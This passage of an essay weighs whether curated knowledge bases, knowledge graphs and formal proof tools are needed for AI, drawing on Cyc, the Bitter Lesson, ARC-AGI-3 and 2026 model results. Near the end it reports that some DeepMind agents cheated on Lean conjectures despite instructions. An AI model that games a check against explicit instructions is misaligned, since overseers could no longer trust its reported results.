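The new resource would use a more expressive language than Wikidata's and give a source for each piece of knowledge. Programmers could install parts of it with a single command. It would also be open to everyone, unlike Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's closed system may help explain its lukewarm reception outside Cycorp.

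These are good reasons to think the resource would be useful. Chaudhri and colleagues also say it is necessary for more human-like reasoning, but their argument for this is weaker. They point out that people easily beat chatbots at basic arithmetic because people learn rules. That was a fair criticism of the chatbots in the 2023 study they cite, but a model can now do the calculation by writing and running a short program, which doesn't require a store of facts.

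Their other support is the survey in which 61.8% of participants thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, published the results in a report (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, two-thirds were from academia and about a fifth were students. Only slightly over 55% answered the questions about reasoning, so the 61.8% probably represents about 160 people.

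The report doesn't print the exact question. It describes the answers as estimates of "the minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for reaching human-level reasoning". The breakdown was:

| Estimate | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| 75% or more | 24.8% |
| At least 50% but under 75% | 37.0% |
| 25% or less | 38.2% |

Nobody answered between 25% and 50%, which suggests that people chose from a few fixed options and that many chose the middle one. "Half" is also ambiguous, since it could mean half of the program, the computing time or the methods. Someone imagining a language model that writes code could give the same answer as someone imagining Cyc.

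When AAAI asked which properties a process must have to count as reasoning, only 23.7% of respondents chose the use of a formal system and solver, which fits poorly with the 61.8%. The survey also predates the models of 2026, so it is weak evidence about what those models need.

### From foundation to layer

More recent arguments for explicit knowledge tend to give it a smaller role. In early November 2026, researchers met at a summit in Crete to discuss how structured knowledge could become "a practical foundation" for AI agents. Their joint statement, *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues, 2026), sets out eleven principles. One is that knowledge graphs work best as a "reliability and structure layer" within a larger memory. An agent also has to remember its experiences, its skills and what it is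 currently doing.

The statement gives simple rules for managing such a memory. An agent should keep an item only if its value exceeds its cost by some margin, and should look for evidence when it isn't confident enough in a memory. It should change its stored facts only if they would still be consistent with the ontology. Tzitzikas and colleagues add that a consistent fact can still be wrong. For example, an agent could record that a customer has moved to Leeds when she has moved to Leicester without breaking any rule.

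They also say that an organization should adopt an ontology if the gain in quality is worth more than the cost of building and maintaining it. That is sensible, but they acknowledge that there are no agreed measures of an ontology's quality or business value, so few organizations could make this comparison. The technology company Huawei supported the summit, and three of the authors work for or advise it.

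Gao and colleagues give a more distinctive reason for writing knowledge down, which is that companies replace AI agents every few months. An agent might learn that when a payment times out, it should check the order history before trying again. Nobody can read this lesson or move it to another model if it exists only in the agent's weights. Writing it down, with its source and the conditions under which it holds, lets the next agent use it, just as a physics student reads about mechanics instead of rediscovering it.

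This is a strong argument for keeping records, but those records could often be written in plain English. Gao and colleagues count text as a form of explicit knowledge, and they want researchers to compare their approach with agents that work from the raw records.

King (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that a machine scientist must combine neural networks with logic, probability and formal records. An early example was Adam, a robot that studied yeast. It represented competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis. This makes the reasoning behind a discovery much easier to check. But King also thinks science suits AI because each problem is narrow, so the machine doesn't need comprehensive knowledge of the world. A general store of knowledge like Cyc would therefore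 be largely unnecessary.

### The case against building knowledge in

The best-known argument against projects like Cyc comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, describes a pattern that recurs across 70 years of AI research:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program.
2. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying.
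3. Progress slows, and the built-in knowledge starts to get in the way.
4. A more general method overtakes the program by using far more computing power for search or learning.

The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton thinks the world is too complicated for people to write down, so they should build "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

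Cyc fits this pattern very well. The language models that overtook it fit Sutton's ideal less neatly, because they contain a great deal of what people have discovered, although nobody had to formalize it first. The lesson also doesn't rule out explicit structure, since the chess program searched using the explicit rules of chess. Sutton's argument is entirely about performance, so it gives no reason to think that a more capable system will be easier to audit.

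In *Knowledge Graphs*, the software architect Tim Kellogg (2026) applies the lesson to graphs, and begins by admitting to hating them. They take experts a long time to design and contain only what somebody thought was important. Models keep improving without any effort from the people who use them, so Kellogg thinks it is better to build on those improvements than to devise a clever ontology.

Kellogg has nonetheless come to like graphs for jobs that require completeness. A model asked to find every problem of some kind may find different ones each time because it starts from scratch. A graph keeps the list of problems from one attempt to the next. One hacking tool stores a target's computers and services in one graph and its own goals and findings in another, which helps it try every possible attack on every part of the target.

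Kellogg also keeps a graph of AI news, which stores what people have reported, whether or not it is true. Over 12 hours, an agent told to flag anything that conflicted with the graph sent updates that Kellogg would otherwise have missed. Kellogg had tried this with plain text before, but the instructions about what counted as surprising grew so detailed that they amounted to an ontology anyway.

This is one engineer's experience, not a controlled comparison. It is still some evidence, because Kellogg initially disliked graphs and the result agrees with the retrieval experiments in which graphs helped with counting. Kellogg isn't sure the advantage will last, but notes that ordinary code can process a graph with far less computation than a language model needs.

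### What the best systems of 2026 used

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of games that come without instructions. The player has to explore each one to discover its rules and goal. The designers avoided language and knowledge of the outside world. People could solve all the games, while the leading models scored under 1% when the test appeared in March.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In one set of runs, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, at 100% in November.

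These models used a lot of explicit structure. Astra invented a shorthand for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for moving coloured parts of a puzzle. When it could also run code, it wrote new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened. A much smaller model from Tufa Labs used a similar method to win a prize that ARC Prize (2026) offered for open-source entries.

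Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted machines to hold knowledge as separate rules that they could inspect and repair, and Astra did something like this. But Astra wrote the rules itself, for one game at a time. The test provides little evidence about whether a store of common sense would help elsewhere, because the games were designed not to require one.

Astra's score fell to 62.7% when it could carry forward only its written notes, without the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's own set-up preserves. Its notes had therefore left out things it later needed, and anyone deciding what to put in a knowledge graph runs the same risk. The drop isn't evidence that written knowledge is inferior, since the hidden reasoning may be partly in words too.

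FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that require knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes earlier runs in which models could search the web and run code, but GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's 2025 model, solved only 13% of the problems. Access to those tools therefore can't explain most of the improvement, and neither tool is a knowledge graph.

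OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is even more informative because finding it and verifying it were separate stages. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in roughly 88 hours. According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, their two tools were a stored copy of the internet and the ability to run code. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

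The agents solved the problem before the Lean version existed, so the Lean version served mainly to help others trust the proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* explains that anyone can run the check without taking OpenAI's word for the mathematics. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) notes that other conjectures recently settled with AI have also come with Lean proofs, although writing such proofs was extremely tedious until very recently. Language models have eased the knowledge acquisition bottleneck here too.

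### Is a proof checker a kind of knowledge base?

A Lean proof is in one sense explicit knowledge, since it is a set of formal statements and usually builds on a large library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians wrote by hand. Chaudhri and colleagues mention Lean as a possible language for their new resource. They contrast it with Wikidata, whose triples record that Stokes' theorem generalizes Green's theorem but can't express how, a limitation Lenat also criticized.

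But Lean's library differs from a store of facts about the world because mathematical definitions are exact and theorems have no exceptions, so a chain of a thousand steps is as certain as its premises. Cyc's rules are true only most of the time, so a long chain of them can reach a false conclusion even if every step follows. A checker also can't verify facts about the world, such as whether Wellington was sad.

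Code is even less like a knowledge graph. A program that solves a maze contains a procedure, and it can be useful without containing any facts about people or places. The results of 2026 are therefore good evidence that capable systems benefit from symbolic tools, but no evidence that someone has to give those systems a graph of the world.

### Would explicit knowledge fix the remaining failures?

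Tzitzikas and colleagues say that AI agents still forget, make things up and sometimes contradict themselves when somebody rewords a question. The agents' actions also come with few guarantees. How much explicit knowledge would help depends on the failure.

Suppose an AI system recommends amoxicillin to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. A knowledge graph can contain the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin and a rule against prescribing drugs to which a patient is allergic. A program can then use them to block the recommendation every time. A good language model can already identify amoxicillin as a penicillin, so the graph mainly adds a guarantee that the check will happen.

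If nobody recorded the allergy, the check will wrongly pass. And if a doctor's note says only that she came out in hives after her last course of antibiotics, something has to read the note and recognize a possible allergy, which the rule's guarantee doesn't cover.

A graph or database can completely fix some failures, such as a model's lack of information from private records. If a model keeps missing items when it goes through a list, a program can go through the list instead. When stored facts contradict each other, explicit knowledge mostly helps people notice the problem. A program can find that two stored dates of birth for the same person conflict, but it needs other evidence to determine which is right.

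Misconduct is a different kind of problem. The Next Web reports that DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean, and that 14% cheated after being told not to. More knowledge would have done little to prevent this, because the agents already had the instruction. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof, but a person still has to check that the formal statement is the one they wanted proved.

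### Whose position has changed?

Lenat's view changed the most. He had once insisted that hand-written knowledge come first, but by 2023 he wanted language models to help write it. Marcus later described their joint paper as a call to reconcile the symbolic tradition with language models.

Marcus seems to have changed his view less. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue against the view that "scaling is all you need" and say that large models still have trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. Systems that write code and Lean proofs support their view that neural networks and symbolic tools should be combined. But the models learned to use those tools through training and often choose when to use them, which is very different from the hand-built store of knowledge that Lenat had in mind.

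Chaudhri and colleagues still call curated knowledge necessary, but they now expect language models to help collect and formalize it. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's staff expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems to solve an unfamiliar game, but they have since changed their minds. They still don't claim that Astra is a general AI, because the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike the real world.

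Reliability has to count towards human-level ability, as a defender of the foundation claim could argue. An accountant who makes up one figure in twenty is a bad accountant, however good the other nineteen are. But reliability has been improving without hand-written knowledge, as the steep fall in wrong answers on AA-Omniscience shows.
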